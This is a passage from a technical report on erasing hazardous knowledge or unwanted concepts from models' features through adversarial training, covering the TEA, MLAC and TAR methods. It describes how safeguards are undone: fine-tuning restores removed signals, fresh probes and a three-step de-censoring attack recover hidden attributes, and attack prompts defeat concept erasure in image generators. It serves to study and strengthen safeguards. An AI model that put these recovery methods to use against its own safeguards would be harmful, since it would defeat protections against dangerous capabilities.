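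Let the source domain be benign questions and the target domain hazardous ones. The bound guarantees that the model answers hazardous questions well if it answers benign questions well, if its features match across the two domains, and if one rule for reading answers from those features works in both. In the yes-or-no example, all three terms on the right side of the bound are zero.

Matching the features can therefore destroy the capability only if β is large, meaning that no single rule gives the right answers in both domains. β is probably least likely to be large when the benign set closely resembles the hazardous one. For example, a rule that gives the right answers about harmless viruses may work equally well for dangerous ones.

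### When matching features does prevent harm

The guarantee is more useful when the output is harmful in itself, whatever the prompt was. For instance, a nude image is a nude image regardless of the request that produced it. Farashah and colleagues' method, TEA, retrains only the text encoder of an image generator and freezes the part that draws the picture. It trains the encoder and adversary in alternating steps instead of using a GRL, but it has the same aim. They prove that

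concept rate on unwanted prompts ≤ concept rate on harmless prompts + ½ d

The concept rate is the share of images that contain the unwanted concept, and d is the measure defined above, taken over a broad enough class of classifiers. The argument is that a frozen generator has a fixed probability of drawing the concept from any given features. If unwanted and harmless prompts produce the same features equally often, they must also produce the concept equally often. Harmless prompts almost never produce it, so unwanted prompts would almost never produce it either. If the best classifier could flag 60% of the unwanted prompts and 50% of the harmless ones, d would be 0.2, and the concept rates for the two kinds of prompt could differ by at most ten percentage points.

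TEA works well against hostile prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, it reduced the average success rate of three sets of attack prompts from 92.6% to 1.1%.

The same reasoning could apply to a language model asked for a long document that is dangerous in itself, such as a laboratory protocol. It doesn't help with the yes-or-no questions, because a bare "yes" is harmless and equally common in both domains. A language model also runs its encoder again after each word, so the features would have to match on the model's partial answers as well as on the prompts.

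The adversary would also have to consider the features of all the tokens together. Suppose two tokens each have a feature of +1 or −1, and the signs agree in hazardous texts but differ in benign ones. Each feature has the same distribution in both domains, so an adversary that reads one token at a time does no better than chance, but the product of the two features always identifies the domain. TEA's adversary reads one token at a time, although each token's features carry some information about the rest of the prompt. When Farashah and colleagues restricted the adversary to the words that named the concept, one attack's success rate rose from 1.2% to 28.3%. They explain that the encoder had spread the concept to other tokens, where the generator could still read it.

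The bound doesn't cover fine-tuning the encoder, which can undo the match. Farashah and colleagues leave relearning to future work and exclude attackers who modify the weights.

### The best case for a task-label adversary

A task-label adversary has its own guarantee. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, study people who want to share data without revealing a private attribute such as age. They show that the lowest loss of an unlimited adversary equals the uncertainty about the attribute that remains once the features are known. Call this uncertainty H and measure it in bits. At the optimum of their game, anyone who guesses a two-valued attribute from the features must be wrong at least this often:

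H / (2 log₂(6/H))

If the features contain no information about an evenly split attribute, H = 1 and the formula guarantees an error rate of at least 19%. The actual error rate would be 50%, so the bound is loose, but it holds for any classifier that uses the features.

The theorem assumes that the attacker has no other information about the attribute. This is reasonable when a person shares processed data and keeps the original. But a developer who publishes a model's weights also releases the layers before and after the protected features, and either set of layers may store such information.

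An unlimited adversary could also supply the answer to any question it recognised, as if it had memorised them all. The encoder could defeat it only by hiding the question, but then the model couldn't respond sensibly. A useful task-label adversary therefore has to be limited and, as before, its failure doesn't show that a stronger adversary would fail.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that removing an attribute can reduce accuracy on the task the developer wants to keep. In the extreme case where the attribute and the task coincide, no encoder can remove the attribute and preserve the task. Dual-use knowledge comes close to this case when the same fact answers both a medical question and a weapons question.

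### An unreadable signal that returns in three steps

For a second example, suppose the encoder really has removed the signal from its features. The network's output is v·w·b, where the input b is +1 or −1, w is the encoder's weight, and v is a weight in the upper layers, equal to 1. The correct output is b. Gradient reversal has driven w to 0, so the feature w·b is 0 for every input and no adversary of any size can recover b from it.

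An attacker now fine-tunes w, using half the squared error as the loss. Since b² = 1, the loss is ½(w − 1)² and its gradient is w − 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step is

w ← w − 0.5(w − 1)

and w goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Three steps restore seven-eighths of the original output, and its sign is correct after the first. Recovery is fast because unlearning changed only one number, and the rest of the network was ready to use the signal as soon as it returned.

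Sepahvand and colleagues point out in their paper on SURE that processing cannot add information, so an unlearned model may look closer to a retrained one when researchers compare losses than when they compare weights. For the same reason, comparing features can make unlearning look more complete than it is.

The example doesn't show that the network had kept any knowledge, because the attacker teaches the rule directly through the fine-tuning data, and a never-trained control with the same v would learn it just as fast. A modified example can distinguish retained knowledge from newly taught knowledge. Suppose the upper layers store the answers to five questions as v₁ to v₅, each +1 or −1, and the output for question i is w·vᵢ. With w = 0, the model answers none of them. The attacker fine-tunes w on the first four questions, and it rises towards 1 as before. The model can now also answer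 the fifth question, although the attacker never supplied that answer, whereas a never-trained control could only guess. Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts is designed to detect this kind of recovery, which could happen if an adversary in the middle of a language model left the facts in the upper layers untouched.

Both versions are much simpler than a language model, where a capability may depend on many layers and damage to several of them can slow recovery. Even the first version recovers more slowly if unlearning reduces both v and w to 0.01 and the attacker trains both. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so both grow slowly at first, and the output takes 13 steps to reach 0.875 instead of three. If both weights were exactly zero, both gradients would be zero and fine-tuning could not change either weight. Real attackers also have noisy gradients, limited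 data and billions of weights to adjust. The illustration proves that fast recovery is possible when features are unreadable, but we can't use it to predict how fast a language model would recover.

### When the adversary uses the wrong features

An adversary may also detect something that is only correlated with the unwanted signal. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even under favourable assumptions. They consider a classifier with a main task, such as predicting someone's profession, and an unwanted concept, such as gender. They assume the features divide cleanly into task features and concept features, and that the concept features alone can identify the concept perfectly.

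Even so, a linear classifier trained to detect the concept will also use the task features if they help with the hardest examples. The proof assumes max-margin training, which places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. A correlated feature can increase that distance even when it doesn't improve accuracy.

The same effect can make adversarial removal fail. In Kumar and colleagues' theorem, a trainable linear layer turns frozen features into new ones. The task classifier and the adversary are both linear, and the proof reduces their input to a single number. For illustration, let m be the task feature and c the concept feature. In 80% of examples, m and c are both +1 or both −1. In the rest, either m = 3 and c = −1, or m = −3 and c = +1.

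- The intended encoder outputs m alone. The nearest examples are at a distance of 1 from the task boundary.
- A bad encoder outputs 0.8m + 0.6c. The distance is 1.4 when the features agree and 1.8 when they disagree, so the margin is wider.

The two encoders' outputs always have the same sign, so an adversary that predicts the concept from the sign is right 80% of the time with either one. Its accuracy therefore cannot show that the bad encoder still uses the concept. The main-task objective favours the bad encoder because its margin is wider. Under further assumptions about how strongly the concept predicts the task label on the hardest examples, Kumar and colleagues prove that the bad encoder also scores better on the combined objective, so training would move away from the intended encoder.

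Their proof that removal damages the main task concerns null-space projection, a related method that trains a linear classifier to find the concept and then deletes the direction in the features that the classifier uses. If this direction includes task features, the method also deletes part of those, and repeating it many times can destroy them completely.

#### Tests beyond the proof

Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without the restrictive assumptions, using RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than current ones. In one, the model judged whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never", which often occur in contradictions. In two others, the classifier had to analyse tweets without using the author's gender or race. The team trained the encoder jointly with a linear adversary through a GRL and tried GRL strengths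 from 0.00001 to 2.

The experiments measured dependence on the concept using examples that break its usual correlation with the task label, such as contradictions without negation words. The score compares a classifier's accuracy on these examples with that of a classifier that doesn't use the concept, and zero means no dependence. On the contradiction task, gradient reversal lowered the score but didn't bring it to zero at any strength. On the tweets, it made no significant difference. The adversary's accuracy on the contradiction task stopped falling at about the level that the correlation between task and concept would produce by itself, so that accuracy couldn't show whether the concept had been removed.

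In another test, the team started with a classifier that did not use the concept and applied gradient reversal on correlated data. The classifier then began to use the concept. The adversary failed to prevent this change but may not have caused it, since ordinary training on the same data might have had the same effect. A comparison on synthetic sentences is stronger evidence of harm, because ordinary training produced a score of zero there and adversarial training produced a nonzero score.

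Null-space projection did more obvious damage. On the contradiction task, it left a classifier that hadn't used the concept guessing at random whenever task and concept were correlated in the data used for removal.

#### How far the proof applies to language models

Some of the assumptions make removal easier than it would be in a language model. One is that hazardous and harmless knowledge occupy separate features, which is unlikely in practice. *RepSelect*, a paper on more selective unlearning, argues that existing methods are weak because they target representations that the forget and retain data share. Without the assumption of separate features, clean removal would probably be harder, although the theorem would no longer strictly apply.

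Other assumptions make removal look harder than it may be. The proof reduces the features to one number, whereas a language model's layers pass on thousands. A nonlinear adversary could also detect patterns that a linear one misses. The encoder in the proof can only recombine frozen features, but gradient reversal in a language model would also change how the lower layers compute them. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the frozen features as a limitation, which is why they trained the encoder in their adversarial experiments. The max-margin argument also fits classification better than next-word prediction, where there is no boundary between right and wrong answers because several continuations are often reasonable.

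The training data also differs. In Kumar and colleagues' setting, the same examples carry both labels, so the encoder does better on the main task when it keeps the concept. In unlearning, the retain loss usually covers only benign text, where the domain label never varies, so it does not directly reward the model for marking a text as hazardous. The retain loss can still preserve hazardous knowledge indirectly if benign text relies on the same features.

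An adversary uses whatever separates its two sets, and this part of the argument carries over best. If the benign set is encyclopedia articles, the sets differ in vocabulary and style as well as subject, and the encoder has to hide all of these differences.

Kumar and colleagues suggest training on pairs of texts that differ only in the unwanted concept. TEA's training data comes close to this, since each unwanted prompt has harmless versions of the same scene. After training, a linear classifier was worse at separating unwanted prompts from their harmless versions but could still separate them almost perfectly from unrelated captions, so the encoder had not simply made all text look alike. Such pairs are easy to write for nudity, where changing a few words is enough, but would be much harder to write for a virology question, because the same words may describe both the hazard and the legitimate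 science.

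## Tests on small classifiers: what remains in the features

Real adversaries are not ideal, so researchers have had to measure how much of a signal adversarial training leaves in the features. Most of the early measurements come from fairness and privacy research between 2018 and 2021, which tried to stop classifiers from using attributes such as race, gender or age. The networks were tiny by present standards and had no hazardous knowledge, but the experiments gave the first clear warning that a signal can remain in the features even when the adversary predicts it no better than chance.

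### A fresh probe on tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small classifiers, each on about 160,000 tweets. The encoder was a one-layer LSTM, which read each tweet word by word and kept a running summary of 300 numbers. A label predictor used this summary to predict either whether the tweet was happy or sad or whether it mentioned another user. An adversary read the same summary through a gradient-reversal layer (GRL) and predicted one attribute of the author.

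The race labels came from each writer's location and choice of words, so in practice the adversary was learning to separate African-American English from standard American English, which is similar to what a domain-label adversary does. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that guessing would score 50% on every attribute.

During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a fresh probe on its features, using the same architecture and tweets. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the share of the probe's advantage over guessing that gradient reversal removed.

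| Main task | Attribute | Probe accuracy without an adversary | Probe accuracy after gradient reversal | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 59% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 39% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 16% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 22% |

The adversary in the first row scored 49.0%, so a developer who relied on that score would have concluded that the features held no information about race. The probe had no more capacity or data than the adversary. It probably did better because it was trained on a fixed encoder, while the adversary was trained on an encoder that was constantly being updated to make the adversary less accurate.

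Elazar and Goldberg tested whether overfitting could explain why probes still recovered the attributes, meaning that the encoder had hidden them only in the tweets it trained on. They trained probes on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. The probes scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the encoder had not hidden the attributes even there. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, a probe identified race with 59.7% accuracy in the sentiment case, compared with 56.0% on the original test tweets.

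They also looked for the source of the leak by combining parts of an undefended encoder with parts of their best-defended one. With a defended LSTM and undefended word embeddings (the initial features for each word), a probe predicted race with 59.3% accuracy. With an undefended LSTM and defended embeddings, it reached 67.8%, slightly more than the 64.5% for a fully undefended encoder. Most of the protection therefore came from the LSTM.

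Rare words seem to have contributed to the leakage as well. The tweets that most consistently leaked contained significantly rarer words, and the encoder gets few chances to change the features of a word that seldom appears in training. This could matter for hazardous knowledge, because much of its vocabulary is technical and rare.

### Larger, stronger and more numerous adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary in three ways. They gave it up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, raised the reversal strength λ from 1 to as much as 5, and trained several adversaries at once. The table shows the fresh probe's accuracy for the best setting of each method. The race results come from the sentiment task, and the gender and age results come from the mention task.

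| Setting | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| Standard adversary | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Best larger adversary | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Best stronger reversal | 57.3% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

Each change lowered the probe's accuracy on at least one attribute, but none brought it down to 50%. The table overstates the benefit of larger adversaries and stronger reversals, because it reports the best of several settings, chosen after the fact. With an adversary of 5,000 hidden units, the probe predicted age with 60.2% accuracy, slightly better than with no adversary. The sentiment classifier failed to learn its own task when λ was 5 or when it was trained against an ensemble of ten adversaries. Combining the changes brought no further gain, and neither did resetting the adversary at intervals, giving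 it more layers, or training it before switching on the reversal.

Removal was harder when the attribute was correlated with the main task. In one version of the data, 80% of the tweets with one sentiment came from one racial group, and 80% of those with the other came from the other group. After standard gradient reversal, the probe still predicted race with 60.6% accuracy. Larger adversaries raised the accuracy to between 63.8% and 69.4%, and using five adversaries lowered it from 60.6% to only 58.6%.

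One weakness of an ensemble is that all its members may learn to detect the same thing. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, added a penalty that pushed three adversaries to use different aspects of the features. They trained on tweets in which race and sentiment were correlated, and the results depended on where they looked:

- In the classifier's behaviour, bias fell sharply. Without an adversary, the rate at which it correctly recognised one of the two sentiments differed by 31.8 percentage points between the racial groups. The diverse ensemble cut this gap to 8.4 points, and overall accuracy rose from 71.6% to 74.5%.
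- In the last hidden layer, very little changed. A linear probe identified race with 85.6% accuracy without an adversary and 84.5% with the diverse ensemble.

The encoder had not hidden the signal even from the linear probe, a simpler classifier than the adversaries. Han and colleagues partly attributed this to their design, which kept the pretrained encoder frozen and trained only two layers above it. They concluded that adversarial training must also change the pretrained layers to have any chance of removing the signal from the features. Their result matters for unlearning because it shows that a model's behaviour can improve a great deal without much change in what its features contain.

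### Whether the leaks were real

A fresh probe can also exaggerate a leak. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, repeated the gender and age experiments. They suspected that the probe had learned quirks of one sample of tweets. For instance, a slang word may be common among the women in one dataset without being typical of women elsewhere.

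They first tested the probes on text by writers who were absent from the training data. After gradient reversal, the probes scored 53.7% on gender and 53.5% on age, less than Elazar and Goldberg had found but still significantly above chance. They then tested the probes on tweets from two other collections, and on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media posts. Most scores were close to 50%, with the main exception being age in blogs, at 55.1%.

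Probes on the undefended encoder did no better on these new sources, scoring between 50.3% and 51.6%. The encoder had apparently held little general information about gender or age for the adversary to remove. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the original experiments had not shown a bias that would affect the classifier on new data.

This considerably weakens the gender and age results, but Barrett and colleagues didn't retest race, which was the strongest signal and the one most closely tied to language. They also describe their findings as separate from the earlier paper's main claim, that adversarial training doesn't always remove an attribute.

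The same problem could arise with hazardous knowledge, because a probe trained on WMDP questions might learn only that the longest option is often correct. Researchers should therefore test the probe on questions from a different source and run the same probe on a never-trained control.

### Seven datasets and a way to undo the censoring

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, tested adversarial removal, which they call censoring, on a wider range of data. They trained an encoder and an adversary against each other, as in gradient reversal, and compared this with the information-theoretic method of Moyer and colleagues, which has no adversary. They then trained a new probe, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the last hidden layer. The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent.

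| Dataset and main task | Signal to remove | Guessing | No censoring | Adversarial | Information-theoretic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records: illness score | Age group | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 26.6 |
| UTKFace: gender | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| FaceScrub: gender | Identity | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 10.6 |
| Places365: indoor or outdoor | Type of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| Twitter: author's age | Author | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | – |
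| Yelp: review score | Author | 15.9 | 33.1 | 27.3 | – |
| PIPA: identity | Whether two faces share a photo | 68.5 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 82.0 |

Adversarial censoring reduced recovery of the censored attribute nearly to the level of guessing only on PIPA, a collection of photographs from public albums, where it also cut accuracy on the main task from 77.3% to 52.0%. On the health records it had almost no effect. The information-theoretic method removed more of the censored information on three of the five datasets where both methods ran, and lowered main-task accuracy by about one to two points. On PIPA it removed less than adversarial censoring and cut main-task accuracy further, to 29.6%.

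Earlier researchers had reported that much less of the censored attribute remained in the features on some of these tasks. Song and Shmatikov explain that the earlier tests used logistic regression, a simpler classifier than the adversary the encoder had trained against. They also found that stronger adversarial censoring didn't help. It mainly hurt performance on the main task for FaceScrub and Twitter, and it made the censored attribute easier to recover for UTKFace and Yelp.

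Next they built a stronger attack, called de-censoring. The attacker has some labelled examples and can run them through the censored encoder. The attack has three parts:

1. Train a separate, uncensored network to predict the sensitive attribute, and record its features.
2. Train a one-layer network to turn the censored features into something close to the uncensored ones.
3. Train a probe on the converted features.

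On UTKFace this raised the accuracy for race from 53.3% to 59.4%, recovering most of what the adversary had removed. Accuracy rose from 12.6% to 19.7% for scene type on Places365, and from 30.2% to 40.4% for identity on FaceScrub. Song and Shmatikov list the FaceScrub gain as 12.24 points, but their own accuracies differ by 10.14. The information-theoretic method held up better, losing at most 5.8 points, also on FaceScrub.

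On FaceScrub, the ordinary probe had scored only 33.7% on uncensored features, less than the attack scored on censored ones. Converting features can't add information about the input, so the identities were already in the censored features and the ordinary probe had missed many of them. Even a fresh probe therefore gives only a lower limit on how much information remains.

Song and Shmatikov also showed that a network's features can reveal an attribute that never varied in its training data. They trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then probed the classifiers' features on faces of four races. The probes identified race with 60.8% to 62.0% accuracy, almost the same as when the training data included all four. An adversary could not have prevented this, because it would have had only one race to learn from. Similarly, if a forget set omits part of a hazardous subject, the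 adversary has no examples of that part to learn from.

### Censoring one layer or several

The probes so far used only the last hidden layer. An attacker with the weights can take features from any layer, so Song and Shmatikov also examined the inner layers of the FaceScrub network. This network has three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, followed by two fully connected layers. Song and Shmatikov censored one layer at a time. They then kept the network up to a chosen layer, attached a new classifier, and fine-tuned both on a small set of faces to recognise identities.

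The table shows the results for the mildest censoring tested, in percentage points. The second column is the change in accuracy on the original gender task. The last five columns compare the censored network, after fine-tuning, with a control trained from scratch on the same small set. A positive number in these columns means that starting from the censored network still helped the attacker.

| Censored layer | Gender accuracy | Reused up to layer 1 | Up to layer 2 | Up to layer 3 | Up to layer 4 | Up to layer 5 |
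|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.7 | −6.4 | −4.1 | −1.7 | +0.5 | −3.9 |
| 2 | −2.9 | +1.0 | −1.8 | −2.9 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| 3 | −0.6 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +0.7 | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| 4 | −0.2 | +2.0 | +5.2 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +0.5 |
| 5 | +0.1 | +1.5 | +4.5 | +7.4 | +6.1 | +4.5 |

Censoring the top layer gave almost no protection. An attacker who discarded the top two layers and kept the other three scored 7.4 points higher than one who trained from scratch. Censoring the first or second layer removed nearly all of the advantage and often left the attacker worse off than starting with an untrained network.

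The gradient from an adversary at the top of the encoder reaches every layer below, but the encoder can defeat the adversary by changing only its late layers. Song and Shmatikov's comparison of censored and uncensored networks supports this explanation. The features differed most at the censored layer, and moderately censoring a low layer left the higher layers similar to those of the uncensored network.

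Protection in the lower layers was also hard to tune. At the strongest setting, censoring layer 1 or 3 lowered gender accuracy by about 45 points, to the level of guessing, and censoring layer 2 lowered it by 20 points. At the same setting, censoring layer 4 or 5 lowered it by less than one point but still left the attacker a head start of more than five points.

Song and Shmatikov concluded that a developer who wants to prevent this kind of reuse has to censor inner layers too. They tested only one small network and didn't try censoring several layers at once. They also didn't report how much results varied between runs, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

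### What a fresh probe can measure

A newly trained probe tests whether the features still reveal the capability. If it succeeds on new data from a different source, the features certainly still contain the signal.

Probing doesn't measure how much fine-tuning it would take to regain the capability, because the encoder stays frozen during the test. These experiments give no way to convert a probe's accuracy into a number of fine-tuning steps. If a probe predicts race from an encoder's features with 56% accuracy, regaining the capability might take a few steps or a few thousand.

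Race and gender also differ in kind from hazardous knowledge. A classifier infers them from the input, and anyone with the tweets can train a new classifier to do the same. The one Elazar and Goldberg trained reached 83.9% on race. A model that answers a question about a virus has to supply the fact from its weights, so clean features in one layer are weaker evidence that the knowledge has been removed.

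### Methods that replace the adversary

Most later work on removing concepts from features has tried to avoid training an encoder against an adversary. Orgad and Belinkov had given up on adversarial training and compared their own method with two linear alternatives that they considered better at preventing leaks. One was null-space projection, which in Han and colleagues' experiment lowered the linear probe's accuracy on race to 66.6%, compared with 84.5% after adversarial training. A later linear method, LEACE, computes the edit directly and is proven to remove all linearly readable information. None of these methods protects against nonlinear probes, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the general problem as largely open.

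*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) used strong nonlinear probes to compare several erasure methods, including an adversarial one that retrains BERT itself. With the best earlier method, probes on features from a fine-tuned BERT still predicted the unwanted attribute at 12 to 14 points above chance on three datasets.

The paper's own method, Obliviator, minimises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a statistic that roughly measures whether any smooth function of the features is correlated with the attribute. With a suitable choice of functions, HSIC is zero only when the features and attribute are independent. It is computed from a formula, so there is no adversary that can fall behind during training. Obliviator brought the probes' accuracy close to chance on all three datasets. It also preserved more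 useful information when the features came from more capable language models.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) combines an HSIC penalty with a network that must reconstruct the original features from the cleaned ones plus the attribute's label. The reconstruction pushes the cleaned features to keep everything except the attribute. On short biographies encoded by BERT, a five-layer probe identified gender about 56% of the time, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. A classifier still predicted the person's profession with 74% accuracy, compared with at most 61% for Obliviator at a similar level of removal.

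Their proof that an attribute can be removed completely without losing anything else assumes that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping. That assumption is false for their data on toxic prompts, where the topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy. A method that preserved the topic therefore could not have hidden toxicity completely.

Generating text is also harder than classifying it. When Simai and colleagues replaced the final features of the language model Qwen2.5-7B with converted versions at every word, the compression made its output unusable. A version that only adds a correction to the original features kept the text fluent and reduced toxicity.

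These newer methods mostly edit the features of a frozen model, which suits a company that shares features and keeps the model private. They offer little protection once the weights are public, because an attacker can delete the added component and use the original features. A developer could instead use HSIC as the forget term while training the language model itself. That would address the adversary's weakness, but an attacker could still fine-tune the layers that produce the features.

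## Fine-tuning tests of gradient reversal, and adversaries that anticipate fine-tuning

The probes in the previous section left the encoder frozen, but an attacker with the weights can train the encoder too. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, tested gradient reversal against this attack on a very small language model and saw no protection. They also built a version that simulates the attacker's fine-tuning during training. It resisted the same attacks well, and several teams have since tried to make the idea work on larger models.

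### What an attacker gains from a pretrained model

Henderson and colleagues want a released model to be so unhelpful for a harmful task that an attacker would do just as well starting from random weights. They define two measures of how far a model is from that goal.

The first fixes the number of training examples, n, and compares accuracy or some other score:

E_data(n) = best score from the pretrained model − best score from random weights

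The attacker tries the same range of fine-tuning procedures on the pretrained model and a randomly initialised network, and keeps the best result for each. If the pretrained model reaches 80% with 100 examples and the random network reaches 65%, the pretrained model gives the attacker an advantage of 15 points. Henderson and colleagues average this advantage over several numbers of examples, and an ideal defence brings the average to zero or below.

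If the attacker has plenty of data, even a random network may learn the task, and the pretrained model mainly saves computation. The other measure therefore fixes the target score, p:

E_compute(p) = compute needed from random weights − compute needed from the pretrained model

If a random network needs 1,000 steps to reach 80% and the pretrained model needs 200, the attacker saves 800 steps. Henderson and colleagues define this measure but leave it to future work, so their results cover only data. This gap matters for open-weight models, where the practical question is often how much work it takes to undo a safeguard.

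A control model that was never trained on the hazardous data still has the rest of its pretraining, so it should learn a related task faster than a random network. Matching the random network is therefore a stricter standard than complete removal. It may be too strict for dual-use knowledge, because a model that has to learn virology from nothing has probably lost a lot of ordinary biology.

### MLAC: gradient reversal with a simulated attack

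The method is called meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). Meta-learning trains a model for how it will perform after further training. Researchers usually use it to make a model learn new tasks quickly, but MLAC tries to make the model learn one task slowly.

MLAC starts from adversarial censoring, which is gradient reversal with a task-label adversary, and adds an inner loop that plays the part of the attacker. One round of training goes as follows:

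1. Copy the encoder and the adversary, and fine-tune the copies on the harmful task for K steps.
2. After each step, measure the copies' loss on a separate batch of harmful examples.
3. Update the original encoder to raise the average of those losses while lowering its own loss on the task the developer wants to keep.
4. Update the adversary's starting weights and its learning rate to lower the harmful losses, so that the simulated attacker keeps improving.

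Let θ be the encoder's weights, θ_k the copied encoder's weights after k steps of simulated fine-tuning, L_d the loss on the desired task and L_h the loss on the harmful one. The update to the encoder is

θ ← θ − η ∇[L_d(θ) − (1/K) Σ L_h(θ_k)]

where the sum runs over the K steps. Each θ_k depends on θ, so the gradient passes back through the simulated attack to the weights at which it began.

If we remove the inner loop, the only harmful loss left is the adversary's loss on the current encoder:

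θ ← θ − η ∇[L_d(θ) − L_h(θ)]

This is the encoder update from the domain-adversarial network with λ = 1 and a task-label adversary. Henderson and colleagues likewise describe adversarial censoring as MLAC with K = 0 and no calibration, so their experiment compares plain gradient reversal with MLAC, an extended version of it.

The reversed loss rewards the encoder for making the adversary wrong every time on a yes-or-no task, but an attacker could then get the right answers by swapping the two labels. MLAC therefore calibrates the adversary's outputs before computing the harmful loss, using the best linear correction with every coefficient between −1 and 1. This correction swaps reversed labels back, so the encoder no longer benefits from reversing them.

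#### What the inner loop adds

The network from the theory section, with output v·w·b, illustrates the difference. The correct output is b and the loss is ½(vw − 1)². Suppose the developer can change both weights. The table compares two ways of hiding the signal, with a fine-tuning step that trains both weights at a learning rate of 0.5.

| | v | w | Loss before the attack | Loss after one step |
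|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one weight | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| Shrink both weights | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Plain gradient reversal measures only the loss before the attack, which is the same for both solutions. MLAC also measures the loss after the attack step, which strongly favors shrinking both weights.

Plain reversal couldn't improve on the first solution, because when w = 0 the gradient on v is zero and training never changes v. In MLAC's copy, w has already risen to 0.5, so the gradient on v is nonzero and the reversed update starts to shrink v.

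### The test on biographies

Henderson and colleagues used *Bias in Bios*, a set of short professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. The desired task was to identify profession, and the blocked task was to identify gender. With the original text, even a randomly initialized network learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, because the pronouns revealed it. A pretrained model could hardly improve on that, so the team made the task harder by replacing all pronouns with "they" and "their".

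The model was BERT-tiny, one of the smallest versions of BERT, with a linear classifier on top for each task. The team ran MLAC for 50,000 steps and then attacked the resulting model by fine-tuning it to identify gender on training sets of several sizes.

The tests used a fairly strong attacker. For each attack, an automated search ran 50 fine-tuning trials with different settings, including the number of steps and which layers to freeze. It chose the best settings by their scores on the full evaluation set, which a real attacker with little data could not do. The team repeated the search six times with different random seeds and data samples.

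After fine-tuning, the model trained with plain gradient reversal identified gender about as well as an undefended model. The MLAC model stayed close to the random network at every training set size. The number of simulated steps made a large difference, while calibration helped only modestly. Simulating 16 steps was enough to keep the model near the random network, even though the real attacks ran for up to 1,000.

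The model also kept its ability to identify professions. With few examples, it did better than ordinary BERT-tiny, but MLAC training had already included that task, so the comparison favours MLAC. Henderson and colleagues did not test whether the model could still learn other harmless tasks.

#### How much the result shows

This is good evidence that gradient reversal can fail completely against fine-tuning, since the two methods faced the same attacks and differed mainly in the inner loop. It is less clear why plain reversal failed, because all the reported gender scores were measured after the attack. Reversal may have hidden gender well until fine-tuning quickly brought it back, or it may never have hidden gender well, as often happened in the fresh-probe tests on tweets. The first explanation would be worse for unlearning, because a better-trained adversary would not help.

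The positive result for MLAC is harder to extend to language models. BERT-tiny is thousands of times smaller than the models developers worry about, and the experiment covers a single pair of tasks, one of which has only two possible answers. The attacker also used biographies from the same collection that MLAC had trained on. Henderson and colleagues leave open whether the protection would extend to related datasets or to attacks that train small added components instead of the original weights. They also expect that an attacker could get around the protection by resetting parts of the network, though this would lose some of the benefit of pretraining.

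As in the tests on tweets, a classifier infers gender from the text, so the experiment measures how fast the model can learn a rule. It doesn't test whether facts stored in the weights come back when an attacker trains on different facts, which matters more for hazardous knowledge.

### TAR: simulated attacks on an eight-billion-parameter model

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) applied a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) to hazardous knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TAR first pushes the model's features on hazardous text towards random vectors, much as RMU does. It then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps.

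Passing a gradient back through 64 updates of eight billion weights would take too many computing resources. TAR treats the attack's changes to the weights as a constant, so it can compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it directly to the original ones. Even with this shortcut, training took eight high-end GPUs.

#### Why TAR doesn't reverse the attacker's loss

MLAC raises the same loss that the attacker tries to lower. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on Llama, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps, but the loss at later steps stayed low, so an attacker could have succeeded by fine-tuning a little longer. The loss also has no upper limit, so raising it can make training diverge, as with gradient ascent.

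TAR instead maximises the entropy of the model's predictions after the simulated attack. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. This objective has an upper limit, reached when all tokens are equally likely. For Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the limit is ln 128,256, or about 11.8. Training eventually kept entropy high throughout the simulated attack.

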